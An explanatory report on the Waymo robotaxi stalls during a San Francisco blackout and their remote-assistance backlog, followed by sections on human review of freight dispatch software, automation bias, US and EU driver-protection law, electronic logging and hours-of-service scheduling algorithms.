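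*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency warns that its staff had more urgent things to do than keep records, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

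### How much the delayed answers explain

Waymo blamed the backlog of confirmation requests both in its filing and at a hearing before San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March 2026. The timing that evening fits Waymo's explanation, and so does the way most stops ended, because a car that needs only an answer can drive on once it gets one.

The backlog does not explain every stop. SFMTA records that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic, more than two and a half hours before the time Waymo gives for the surge. Dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. Waymo attributes some of the 1,593 stops to congestion and other drivers, and it has not published how many were at dark signals or how long each lasted. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

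CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. This may have happened in places, but it does not explain the evening as a whole well, because cars without a connection could not have sent the assistants so many requests. Waymo's filing does not mention a network failure.

The assistants' location probably mattered little, because the delay on the link is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes in a queue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

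The number of requests mattered more. At 30 seconds a request, the roughly 70 agents that Waymo reported having on duty in February could answer 8,400 an hour. If all 829 cars had been in the blackout at once and each had asked ten times an hour, as in the invented fleet, they would have made 8,290 requests, leaving almost no agents to help cars in other cities. Waymo has published neither the real request rate nor the time an answer takes, so this shows only that a surge of roughly that size would have been enough to occupy nearly all the agents.

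Some Waymo cars were still on the streets after the company suspended service, and SFMTA received most reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot still had to cross intersections with dark signals, so withdrawing the cars probably generated more requests. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began, whereas most of the damage in the invented fleet occurs within 15 minutes.

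### What Waymo changed and how regulators responded

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests from cars about dark traffic signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Waymo expects the marking to give cars more context and reduce the number of requests.

Context, such as a known blackout, can justify a car's greater confidence that a traffic light is dark. Suppose that on an ordinary day, of 100 lights that look dark to the cameras, 90 really are dark and glare hides the other 10. The car can be only 90% sure and should ask. In a blackout with a hundred times as many dark lights and the same amount of glare, 9,000 of 9,010 really are dark, so the car can be 99.9% sure. Using this context is much better than lowering the threshold, because the car asks less often without taking more risk at each junction. But if staff mark too large an area as blacked out, or leave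 the mark in place after the power returns, the car could be confident that a light is dark when glare is hiding it. Waymo also wrote that its cars would cross such junctions "more decisively", but it has not explained whether this involves a lower threshold as well.

The company told supervisors in March that it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, KQED reports. It also described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for hotline staff, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Triage seems especially useful because the same surge had slowed the hotline that emergency crews needed to get cars moved.

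Waymo calls the blackout a "novel challenge" and argues that the CPUC does not need to address it in its current rulemaking. San Francisco disagrees, and has some evidence that the problem was not new. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long.

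In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), outside expert Koopman says that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake, and Cummings, another outside expert, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. Extra staff would have helped in December, but an earthquake may also bring down the mobile network, and then remote staff can't answer the cars at all. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, has published a call for planning that covers lost communications as well as overwhelmed remote assistants. For the worst emergencies, the cars need an onboard rule for leaving the road without an answer from staff.

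California's two regulators both said soon after the blackout that they were looking into what caused the stops, but neither appears to have published a finding. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and procedures. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to Waymo's expansion. In August, CPUC staff ruled in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the objection was outside the scope of their review, left road safety to the DMV and approved the expansion.

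The commission's rulemaking had not taken up the issue by September either. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) is a commissioner's proposal with no legal force until the commission adopts it. It covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no heading on outages or stalled cars. The detailed account of why the cars stopped therefore still comes almost entirely from the company that runs them.

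## How people review routing and freight decisions

A dispatcher reviewing a freight plan usually has more time than the remote staff who answered requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. The dispatcher can therefore check a plan properly, provided the software flags the plans that need checking and shows what is in doubt.

### What the software decides

Freight planning software prices a load and accepts or declines it, assigns a driver and a truck, chooses the route, predicts the arrival time, and changes the route when something goes wrong. Each decision becomes harder to reverse at some point. For example, a carrier can usually withdraw a quote until the shipper accepts it, and swap drivers until one sets out.

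These decisions share inputs, so one wrong number can cause errors in several of them. If the software underestimates the queue at a warehouse, it may pick the wrong driver, quote too low a price and give an impossible arrival time.

Some planning models already use commercial thresholds. Supply Chain Management Review's *Accept or Reject Loads?* describes a research model for carriers entering a new region. The model estimates the likelihood of getting enough orders to break even, and accepts loads if that likelihood passes a preset level and the trucks have space. Because this threshold only tests whether the work is likely to pay, a carrier needs a separate test of whether the software's information is correct.

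### From plan to decision

A sound process first discards every plan that breaks a hard limit. These limits include the driver's legal hours, bridge heights, the truck's permitted weight, roads closed to hazardous goods, battery range and, for an automated truck, the operational design domain (ODD).

A plan that breaks a limit must never be accepted because the software is highly confident in it. The software's 99.9% confidence that a route is the fastest may be perfectly calibrated, but a trailer 13 feet 6 inches high will still hit a bridge with 13 feet of clearance. Scoring can cause the same mistake. If the software merely adds a penalty to the cost of an illegal plan, it will still choose that plan when the plan saves more elsewhere than the penalty adds.

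Some limits apply to quantities the software can only forecast, unlike a bridge's fixed height. The driving time a trip needs depends on traffic, and an electric truck's range depends on wind and temperature. The software should check these limits using a pessimistic forecast, such as the travel time that only one trip in a hundred exceeds. The plan also needs a legal place to stop in case conditions are even worse. If the data for a check are missing, the plan should fail the check until someone supplies them.

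The software then ranks the remaining plans by cost and punctuality and estimates how likely the best one is to work. It can carry out that plan, queue it for a person to review, or refuse the load if no legal plan exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to software that acts on its own, recommends asking a person if the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set budget. Any one of these is enough, so a carrier following this advice would have a person approve a year-long contract even if the software estimated a high chance of success.

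The guide also recommends asking a person when an action triggers a safety rule. If a plan breaks a legal limit, however, it is better to reject it outright, because a dispatcher can't lawfully approve it and a busy one might do so anyway. Dispatchers should be able to correct wrong data, such as the weight of a trailer that has just been weighed, and rerun the checks, but they should not be able to waive the limit.

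The system logs the options, the inputs, any change a person made and why, and how the trip went. The log can't show how the rejected plan would have gone. If a dispatcher changes a route and the truck arrives late, the original route might have been even slower. To find out whether its dispatchers' changes help, a carrier could follow the software's plan in a random share of low-stakes disagreements and compare the results.

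### One load of paint

Suppose a carrier receives a request at 8 a.m. to move 40,000 pounds of flammable paint about 350 miles by 6 p.m. The software draws up five plans and discards three. The cheapest of the five uses a tunnel closed to flammable liquids, another goes under a bridge that is too low, and a third assigns a six-hour drive to a driver with only five legal driving hours left.

The cheaper of the two remaining plans uses a driver who has eight and a half hours of driving left and would arrive at 4:30 p.m. The software estimates a 97% chance that the driver will be on time. That is above the carrier's 95% threshold, and the price is within the limit for automatic acceptance, so the software books the load without human approval.

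At 1:30 p.m., when the truck is halfway to its destination, a crash closes the highway ahead. The truck will reach the last exit before the queue in 12 minutes, and the software sends the dispatcher a rerouting request.

| Option | Arrival | Legal driving time left on arrival | Doubtful input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the highway | 5 p.m. after a 30-minute closure; not today after a three-hour one | Two hours, or none | How long the closure lasts |
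| Northern detour | 5:20 p.m. | 1 hour 40 minutes | Whether one county road allows flammable loads |
| Southern detour | 6:10 p.m. | 50 minutes | Nothing important |

The software estimates a 98% chance that the northern detour would get the truck there on time. But its record of hazardous-goods restrictions on the county road is 14 months old, so the route fails the legal check regardless of that estimate. The dispatcher phones the county, but nobody answers.

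Staying on the highway is riskier than it looks, because time spent crawling in a queue counts as driving time. After two and a half hours in the queue, the driver would not have enough legal driving time left to reach the customer. She sends the truck south and asks the customer to accept the delivery ten minutes late.

If she had been on another call, the truck would have reached the exit without her reply. The sensible default is the southern detour, which adds ten minutes and breaks no limit. A system that keeps to the old plan when nobody replies would have sent the truck into the queue.

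### What the reviewer needs to see

The dispatcher could judge the request because it showed her the alternatives side by side, the doubtful input for each, the deadline and what would happen if she did nothing. A prompt that said only "Approve northern detour? 98%" would have left out the fact she needed.

Reviewers can't rely on the software's written explanation alone. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which a language model chooses carriers for shippers. The prompt lists 20 carriers and asks for three in order of preference, with a rationale of one or two sentences. The default prompt omits each carrier's remaining capacity, so the model can give a fluent reason for choosing a carrier that is already full. The simulation handles this by offering the load to the second and third choices. A person who read only the rationale could not tell that the first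 carrier was full.

Adding more detail to the screen also has a drawback. In *Implications of technological changes in vehicle routing interfaces for planners’ constraint processing*, Cegarra, Gacias and Lopez (2012) tested three screens on 12 people who had spent nine months at a small fleet consultancy. Each person was given 30 computed plans for moving 4,550 tons of sand and had to find the cheapest one that met a condition, such as a five-day deadline or a closed road. Only five plans met the condition.

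In an experiment by Cegarra and colleagues, people decided faster when they saw all the plans at once than when they clicked through them one by one. Adding a map to each plan slowed them down and increased their mental workload. At least three-quarters found the best plan with each screen, but the experiment was far too small to tell whether any screen made people more accurate. The team calculated that it would have needed 52 participants.

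The experiment also gave the simpler screens an advantage, because the software's plans already accounted for the road closure. A dispatcher needs the map to notice a closure that the plans don't account for. A reasonable compromise is to show all the alternatives in one view and open a map of the doubtful stretch of road.

### How brokers and carriers use exception queues

C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, has published more than most companies about how it divides this work. Its slides from May 2026 describe hundreds of software agents that, by the company's own figures, answer price requests in 32 seconds, create orders from emails in 90 seconds and set appointments in a minute (C.H. Robinson, 2026).

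For price quotes, staff set the pricing strategy beforehand and give feedback to refine it. The slides label this feedback "human in the loop", but don't show anyone approving a quote before it goes out. C.H. Robinson's North American truck business gets about 600,000 quote requests a year, or more than 1,600 a day, so approving each quote individually would defeat the purpose of automating them. The company's chief financial officer says in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* that staff used to answer only 60% to 65% of these requests, and that the company can now answer all of them.

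Missed pickups are handled more like a true exception queue. An AI agent contacts a carrier to ask whether it collected a shipment. If it did, the pickup time goes into the tracking system. If there was a complication, such as goods that were not ready, the software works out the next step. The process can also send exceptions to a person. Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to combat industrywide problem* (2026) reports the company's claim that it has automated 95% of these checks and cut unnecessary return trips by 42%.

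According to *AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson*, from the US National Association of Manufacturers, the agents flag unusual cases for an employee, and people intervene less as the agents improve. None of these accounts gives a confidence threshold, the share of decisions that staff overturn, or the error rate for unreviewed decisions. The 95% figure measures how much work the software does, not how accurately it does it.

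C.H. Robinson also reports that shipments whose orders and appointments its software handled moved to market 11% faster on average between January 2024 and January 2026. This is a correlation from the company's own analysis. If the software tends to handle simpler orders than staff do, its shipments would move faster even without any benefit from the software.

Smaller carriers automate too. Cannon (2025), in *Grand Island Express uses AI to drive greater load visibility*, profiles a Nebraska carrier with 170 refrigerated trucks that has removed most of the human element from dispatch. According to the headline, the software helped raise load volume by 35%. However, the profile appeared in a series on innovative fleets, and many other factors could have contributed to the increase.

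Academic work on a similar task is more cautious. In *Implementing real-time optimization models* (2002), Powell, Marar and colleagues describe software that assigned drivers to loads at a trucking company. They call the project "moderately successful" and concentrate on what made it hard.

Software can also help decide which plans people should review first. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) reports that language models could identify practical faults in computed delivery routes in India, such as a route across a park or a body of water, with high accuracy. Reviewers could start with the routes flagged this way, though a route that passes the check may still have a fault that neither the routing software nor the language model can detect.

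### Whether overrides improve routes

The largest relevant data set covers couriers, who choose their own order of stops, rather than office planners. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) studied 1.4 million deliveries over six months in Shanghai. They modelled travel speeds, calculated the fastest order of stops and compared it with the order each courier followed.

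Couriers went to the calculated next stop 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time with two packages left, but less than 30% of the time with 14 or more. They tended to choose the nearest stop even when that made the rest of the round longer. The median route took 54% longer than the calculated one, according to the model's predictions. Experienced couriers followed the calculated order somewhat more often and lost less time when they departed from it.

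These results, though unfavourable to human judgement, do not test what happens when couriers override a route on a screen, because the researchers calculated the best routes afterwards and did not know what navigation tools the couriers had. The comparison also favours the calculated route by design, because the same speed model is used both to choose that route and to time the courier's. No other order of stops can be faster unless the model's forecasts change during the day. If a courier put off an office block until its reception opened, the comparison would therefore count that as lost time.

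Couriers also took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted for the routes they drove. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that couriers had no better information about traffic. It could also mean that the model leaves out delays such as parking and breaks, which would have slowed the calculated route too.

Amazon has treated drivers' changes to their routes as information. In a 2021 routing contest, it asked teams to predict the order in which its drivers had made their stops, and scored the entries on 3,072 hidden routes. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), which describes one entry, quotes Amazon's explanation that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops go well together. The contest scored teams on how well they imitated drivers, so it doesn't show how much time the drivers' changes saved.

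Better-controlled evidence comes from other kinds of work. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override software. The overrides cut profitability by just under 6% on average but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, presumably because the software had little past data to use. In a Chinese warehouse, Sun and colleagues (2022) predicted when packers would reject the software's choice of box and take a larger one, then changed the software to allow for this. On the targeted packages, the share that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

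Overrides also affect which software a trucking company should buy. In 2000, Powell, Towns and Marar, in *On the value of optimal myopic solutions*, simulated trucking dispatch with uncertain demand, uncertain travel times and users who ignored some recommendations. When uncertainty was high, the mathematically best assignments did only slightly better than simple ones, and one deliberately less exact method beat the best assignments in a wide range of conditions. The savings a vendor claims may therefore shrink considerably once dispatchers start using the system.

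None of these experiments randomly assigned which freight dispatchers could override routes. The indirect evidence favours overrides based on a specific fact the software lacks, such as a closed gate or a new customer's opening hours. It gives much less support to changing a plan because another one feels better. Asking the dispatcher to name the missing fact takes little effort, and the answer can go straight into the data for the next trip.

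### Approving bad suggestions

Dispatchers can also override software too rarely. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, studied aviation professionals who used software to plan flights around bad weather. When the software suggested a route early, people were more likely to choose it, even if it was a poor one. The suggestion affected how they examined the problem, so letting them reject it at the end was not enough to prevent poor choices.

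In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid caught only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it caught 97% of them. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid even though their instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

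Dispatchers can make both mistakes. They may stop looking for problems in plans that the software hasn't queued, and they may approve bad plans that it recommends. Students in a simulator have less experience and less at stake, so their percentages won't apply to dispatchers. A carrier can measure how often its own dispatchers approve bad plans by adding a few with known faults to the queue, blocking them from being carried out, and counting the approvals. For important decisions, it could also have dispatchers look at the options before they see the recommendation.

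### Which laws protect the driver

A routing or freight plan can be illegal because of what it requires the driver to do. Two American rules and two European laws apply to such plans, but not all four cover drivers employed by ordinary trucking companies.

| Law | Whom it binds | Does it cover an employed truck driver? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on coercion (49 CFR 390.6) | Carriers, shippers, receivers and brokers | Yes |
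| US ban on schedules that require speeding (49 CFR 392.6) | Motor carriers | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems | Yes, for some dispatch software, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Usually not, unless the employer is a platform |

### Coercion and impossible schedules in the United States

Section 390.6, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Coercion prohibited* (2026), bars companies and "their respective agents, officers, or representatives" from coercing a driver to break federal safety rules. Under FMCSA's *FAQs* (2026), which are not legally binding, coercion occurs when someone asks a driver to do something that would break a rule, the driver objects, and that party then threatens or takes action against the driver's work or pay. A threat counts as coercion even if the driver refuses the job and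 nothing further happens.

FMCSA's explanation of its coercion rule, *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015), states that shippers and brokers do not have to monitor drivers' hours, and that requesting a delivery that can't be made within the hours-of-service limits is not coercion unless the driver objects. The driver doesn't have to cite a regulation, and a remark such as "they told me to keep driving even when I hit 11 hours" is enough. Independent owner-operators have the same protection as employees.

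Software that phones or messages drivers therefore has to recognise an objection in ordinary speech, stop pressing the driver and pass the conversation to a person. FMCSA also warned that a broker could be liable if it dealt directly with a driver and tried to force an illegal schedule. In 2015 the agency had no information on how often brokers contacted drivers directly. Automated calls make such contact much cheaper, so it may well have become more common.

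If a driver declines a load for lack of hours, the broker or carrier may lawfully give it to someone else. Scoring software might then lower the driver's acceptance score and offer the driver fewer loads in future. FMCSA lists denying future loads and reducing miles among its examples of adverse action, but the definition requires an intention to pressure or punish the driver, and it is unclear how that applies to an automatic score. Carriers can avoid the problem by leaving safety refusals out of the score.

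The coercion rule gives weaker protection against delay. Overdrive reports that a small-fleet owner told FMCSA about a driver who was nearly out of hours when a facility held him for six hours. The carrier had asked the facility and the broker beforehand to make sure he would have a safe place to park, but he never got one. Joe DeLorenzo, then FMCSA's enforcement director, replied that the rule gave the agency authority over a shipper "that causes a violation". His description seems broader than the rule itself. The rule covers threats, and delay alone is not a threat, so the dispatcher's best protection is to plan for the wait.

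Section 392.6 forbids a carrier to schedule a run that a driver could complete on time only by speeding, even if the driver never objects and the carrier makes no threat. A 300-mile run in 4 hours and 20 minutes needs an average of 69 miles per hour, which is illegal on a road with a limit of 65. Software can produce such schedules without anyone intending it if it learns travel times from past trips on which drivers were speeding. The carrier should calculate the shortest legal time for each leg from the posted limits and reject any plan that allows less.

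### Human oversight of dispatch in the European Union

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes workplace software that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or that monitors and evaluates workers. Dispatch software that ranks drivers by past lateness or by how often they accept loads fits this description. Software that only picks the nearest truck whose driver has enough hours left probably does not, although remaining hours do reflect the driver's recent work.

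For high-risk systems, the supplier must design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act also requires measures to keep them aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell affected workers before using the system. The Act does not require a person to approve each assignment.

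These duties were originally due in August 2026. An amending law postponed them, and the new date for workplace systems is 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to review the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and to employ enough people with the authority to override them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

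The directive applies to digital labour platforms, whether their workers are employees or self-employed. A platform provides its service at least partly by electronic means at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. A delivery app that employs its drivers is therefore covered. A conventional haulier generally is not, but one that takes bookings through an app and assigns them automatically comes close to the definition, and national authorities and courts will have to decide whether such companies are covered. Until December 2027, a driver employed by a haulier outside the definition has to rely on data-protection and employment law to challenge automated dispatch decisions.

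## How software keeps human drivers within hours-of-service limits

American law bars carriers from coercing drivers into breaking the hours limits, but drivers can also exceed them because someone underestimated a warehouse queue. To prevent this, planning software needs the exact limits, an up-to-date record of each driver's hours and a forecast of the trip, which is usually the most troublesome of the three.

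### The American limits

Section 395.3 of the federal regulations (FMCSA, 2021) contains the main limits for trucks carrying goods. Land Line's *Against the clock* (2026) describes the same daily limits as still in force in August 2026.

A driver must take 10 consecutive hours off duty before starting a shift. Coming on duty starts a 14-hour window, within which the driver may drive for up to 11 hours. Meals, naps and queues do not normally extend this window, so a driver who starts at 6 a.m. must stop driving by 8 p.m., even after a day spent mostly waiting. The driver may still unload or do paperwork after that.

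After 8 hours of driving, a driver must stop driving for at least 30 consecutive minutes. Fuelling or loading the truck counts as a break. Drivers also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 consecutive days, or 70 hours in 8 days if the carrier operates every day of the week. Loading, inspections and most waiting count towards these totals. Taking 34 consecutive hours off resets them.

Section 395.1 sets out the exceptions (eCFR, *Scope of rules in this part*, 2026). A driver whose truck has a sleeper berth (a bed compartment) may split the 10 hours of rest into two periods. One must be at least 7 consecutive hours in the berth, the other must be at least 2 hours in the berth or off duty, and together they must total at least 10 hours. Neither period counts toward the 14-hour window.

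However, a split rest does not give the driver a full new day of hours. Suppose a driver starts at 6 a.m., drives for five hours, takes three hours off, drives for another six and goes to bed at 8 p.m. The split is complete by 3 a.m., but the hours are counted from 2 p.m., when the first rest ended. Since then the driver has used six hours of driving and six hours of the window, which leaves five hours of driving and eight of the window. If a dispatcher cuts the night's rest short, the midday rest no longer qualifies, and any driving after the original 14 hours becomes a violation.

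Drivers who meet adverse conditions may exceed both the 11-hour and the 14-hour limit by up to two hours to finish the run or reach a safe place. J. J. Keller's *adverse driving conditions* explains that these include snow, ice, fog and unusual traffic that nobody could reasonably have known about beforehand. According to guidance that J. J. Keller reproduces, drivers do not get the extra time if the carrier knew or should have known of the conditions when it dispatched them. Software should therefore never include the extra two hours in a plan. If a carrier's planning screen showed a snowstorm at dispatch, the carrier would have difficulty claiming that the storm was unforeseeable.

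### European limits

The European Union limits driving and rest in Regulation 561/2006, amended in 2020, and limits total working time in a separate directive.

| Limit | United States, goods vehicles | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a day | 11 hours | 9 hours, or 10 twice a week |
| Period for a day's driving | 14 hours from coming on duty | In effect 13 hours, or 15 before a reduced rest |
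| Break | 30 minutes after 8 hours' driving | 45 minutes after 4½ hours' driving, or 15 minutes and then 30 |
| Daily rest | 10 hours | 11 hours, or 9 up to three times between weekly rests |
| Split daily rest | At least 7 hours in the berth and at least 2 more, totalling 10 | At least 3 hours, then at least 9 |
| Weekly limit | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | 56 hours' driving in a week and 90 in two; 60 hours' work in a week and 48 on average |
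| Weekly rest | None required, but 34 hours off resets the weekly total | 45 hours, or a reduced rest of at least 24 with later compensation |
| Unforeseen conditions | Up to 2 extra hours | Enough extra time to reach a suitable stopping place, if safe |

An American driver who does little other work can drive for 66 hours in six days, ten more than the European weekly maximum.

### Fatigue and the case for limits

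When FMCSA revised the US hours-of-service rules in 2003, it estimated that drowsy or fatigued truck drivers caused between 196 and 585 deaths a year. It expected the new rule to save between 24 and 75 lives a year with full compliance. That is only about one-eighth of the deaths at either end of the range, and drivers can still sleep badly in the time off that the rule gives them.

The range is wide partly because investigators cannot measure fatigue after a crash the way they can measure alcohol. In the federal Large Truck Crash Causation Study, which examined 963 crashes from 2001 to 2003, investigators judged 13% of the truck drivers to have been fatigued, but this does not mean fatigue caused 13% of the crashes.

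Some of the evidence on the limits comes from a 2011 study by Blanco and colleagues. According to FMCSA's *Pilot Program To Allow Commercial Drivers To Pause Their 14-Hour Driving Window* (2025), the study found that safety-critical events became modestly more frequent as drivers worked and drove longer, and that breaks counteracted the effect. This is good evidence for requiring breaks but weaker evidence for an 11-hour driving limit rather than one of 10 or 12 hours, because a gradual rise in risk has no obvious cut-off. To get better data, FMCSA announced plans in April 2026 for a new study, *Crash Risks by Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV) Driver Schedules*.

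### What electronic logs record

Most American drivers subject to these limits must use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the truck's engine and records hours automatically. Exceptions include drivers who need a log on no more than 8 days in any 30 and drivers of trucks built before model year 2000. Many short-haul drivers who stay within 150 air miles of their base and finish within 14 hours need only simple time records.

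The driver logs in, and the electronic logging device (ELD) monitors whether the engine is running, whether the truck is moving and how far it has gone. Once the truck exceeds a set speed of at most 5 mph, the device records driving time. If the truck then stands still for five minutes, the ELD prompts the driver to confirm the status. If the driver doesn't respond within a minute, the device switches the status to "on duty, not driving". It also records the time and location at each change of status, and every hour while the truck is moving.

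A driver can correct mistakes, and a carrier can propose corrections for the driver to confirm. The original entry stays in the record, and generally neither the driver nor the carrier can shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically.

The ELD detects much less when the truck is stationary. A driver parked at a warehouse may be loading, waiting beside the trailer or asleep in the berth, and the driver has to enter which. The device cannot detect whether a driver who spent eight hours in the berth slept for all eight. It also does not automatically record work for another carrier, although the limits apply to a driver's combined work for all carriers.

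Even when the logging device records exactly what a truck did, the legal category of that activity can be disputed. Land Line reports that CCS Transportation, an Arkansas carrier with two facilities 1.3 miles apart, asked FMCSA to let drivers log trips between them as "yard moves", even though the trips use public roads. Yard moves count as on-duty time but not as driving.

Europe's equivalent, the tachograph, records driving through a sensor on the vehicle and stores the driver's activities on a personal smart card. Drivers keep the same card when changing trucks or employers, so it gives a fuller record than an ELD account at a single carrier. The tachograph still relies on the driver to distinguish rest from other work when the truck is parked.

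Electronic records make hours violations easier to detect, but they do not necessarily make roads safer. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that compliance with the hours rules improved after the electronic logging device mandate, but crashes did not fall. Drivers for small carriers also committed more unsafe driving offences, including speeding. This supports a complaint in Land Line's *Truckers to FMCSA* that logs accurate to the minute encourage drivers to rush. Carriers that schedule some slack give their drivers less reason to rush.

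### From the log to the dispatch screen

Dispatch software usually gets the driver's current status and recent hours from the ELD supplier. It then shows how much time the driver has left before the next break and under the 11-hour, 14-hour and weekly limits.

These countdowns show the hours a driver has left now, but a dispatcher often needs to know how many will be left several hours ahead. A driver who has nine hours of driving left at noon and waits at a dock until 4 p.m. may still have nine hours of driving left, but four fewer hours of the window in which to use them. The software has to work through the planned day in order, including loading, queues and breaks.

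The software also needs to check how old the data are. If a truck has been out of mobile coverage for two hours, the screen may still show the hours the driver had before the signal dropped. It is safest to assume the driver has been driving ever since. A late correction to the log can change the totals, so the software should recalculate the plan after every correction.

### The scheduling algorithm

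The usual method builds a schedule one activity at a time. For each partial route, it stores the driver's location, the time and several counters in a record called a label. Four counters are enough for the American rules without split rests.

| Counter | What adds to it | What resets it | No driving beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving since the last break | Driving | 30 minutes without driving | 8 hours |
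| Driving this shift | Driving | 10 hours off | 11 hours |
| Window | All time since coming on duty | 10 hours off | 14 hours |
| Weekly hours | All on-duty time | 34 hours off; the oldest day also drops out as a new one starts | 60 or 70 hours |

From each label, the program tries the possible next steps, such as driving on, taking a 30-minute break or resting for 10 hours. It updates the counters and discards any plan in which the driver would drive beyond a limit or reach a customer after closing time. A plan in which the driver unloads in the fifteenth hour can stay, because the window restricts only driving.

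Split rests need extra counters, because the program has to track what the driver did before and after the first rest. It must also reserve time for the second rest, or the first would not count.

The number of plans grows quickly. Four choices at each of ten points on a route produce more than a million combinations. The program therefore drops any plan that is no better than another in any respect. If one plan reaches Dallas at 3 p.m. with six hours of driving used, and another reaches it at 4 p.m. with more time used on every counter, the program drops the later one. But if the later plan included a break that the earlier one still needs, the program has to keep both.

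*The Trip Scheduling Problem* (Archetti and Savelsbergh, 2009) showed that a computer can efficiently decide whether one driver can legally complete a fixed sequence of full truckloads, each with its own time window. The work grows at most with the cube of the number of loads, so doubling the loads multiplies it by up to eight. *Truck Driver Scheduling in the United States* (Goel and Kok, 2012) reduced this to the square, so doubling the stops multiplies the work by up to four. *Truck Driver Scheduling in the European Union* (Goel, 2010) presented a method that finds a legal schedule under the European rules whenever one exists.

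Choosing the order of stops for a whole fleet at once is much harder. *An Exact Method for Vehicle Routing and Truck Driver Scheduling Problems* (Goel and Irnich, 2017) presents the first method that provably finds the best combination of routes and schedules under the American rules. Proving that a plan is the best can take too long for a large fleet, so commercial planners generally settle for a good plan that follows the rules.

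The same algorithms can also compare hours-of-service laws. In *Hours of Service Regulations in Road Freight Transport* (2014), Goel and Vidal planned the same deliveries under the rules of several countries. The European Union's rules gave the lowest accident risk, while Canada's gave the lowest costs. The risk figures are model estimates based on the planned schedules, so they do not show that one country's trucks crash less often.

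### A 600-mile run

Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. with plenty of weekly hours left, spends two hours loading and then has to drive 600 miles at an average of 55 mph.

| Activity | As planned | With one more hour at the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and waiting | 2.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Driving | 10.9 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Break | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 13.4 hours | 14.4 hours |
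| Arrival if the driver could continue | 7:25 p.m. | 8:25 p.m. |

The planned run is legal and ends with 35 minutes left in the window. If the truck spends one more hour at the dock, it will still be about 23 miles from the customer when the window closes at 8 p.m. In practice, the driver has to stop before then, wherever there is a legal place to park.

The driver then needs 10 hours off and arrives at about 6:25 the next morning. The one-hour delay at the dock makes the delivery 11 hours late. The adverse-conditions extension does not cover a slow warehouse. The emergency exception does not apply either, because the guidance specifically excludes shippers' demands.

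### Why the average delay is not enough

A small delay can hold a truck overnight, so a planner needs to know more than the average loading time. For example, two warehouses could both take two hours on average. At the first, every truck leaves after 1¾ to 2¼ hours. At the second, four trucks in five leave after 1½ hours, and the fifth takes four hours.

The two warehouses have the same average loading time, so software that uses only the average calculates 13.4 hours for a truck from either one. But even the slowest truck from the first warehouse arrives within 13.7 hours, while one in five trucks from the second would need 15.4 hours and runs out of time nearly 80 miles from its destination. If those trucks must stop for a 10-hour rest, the average delivery from the second warehouse takes two hours longer than from the first.

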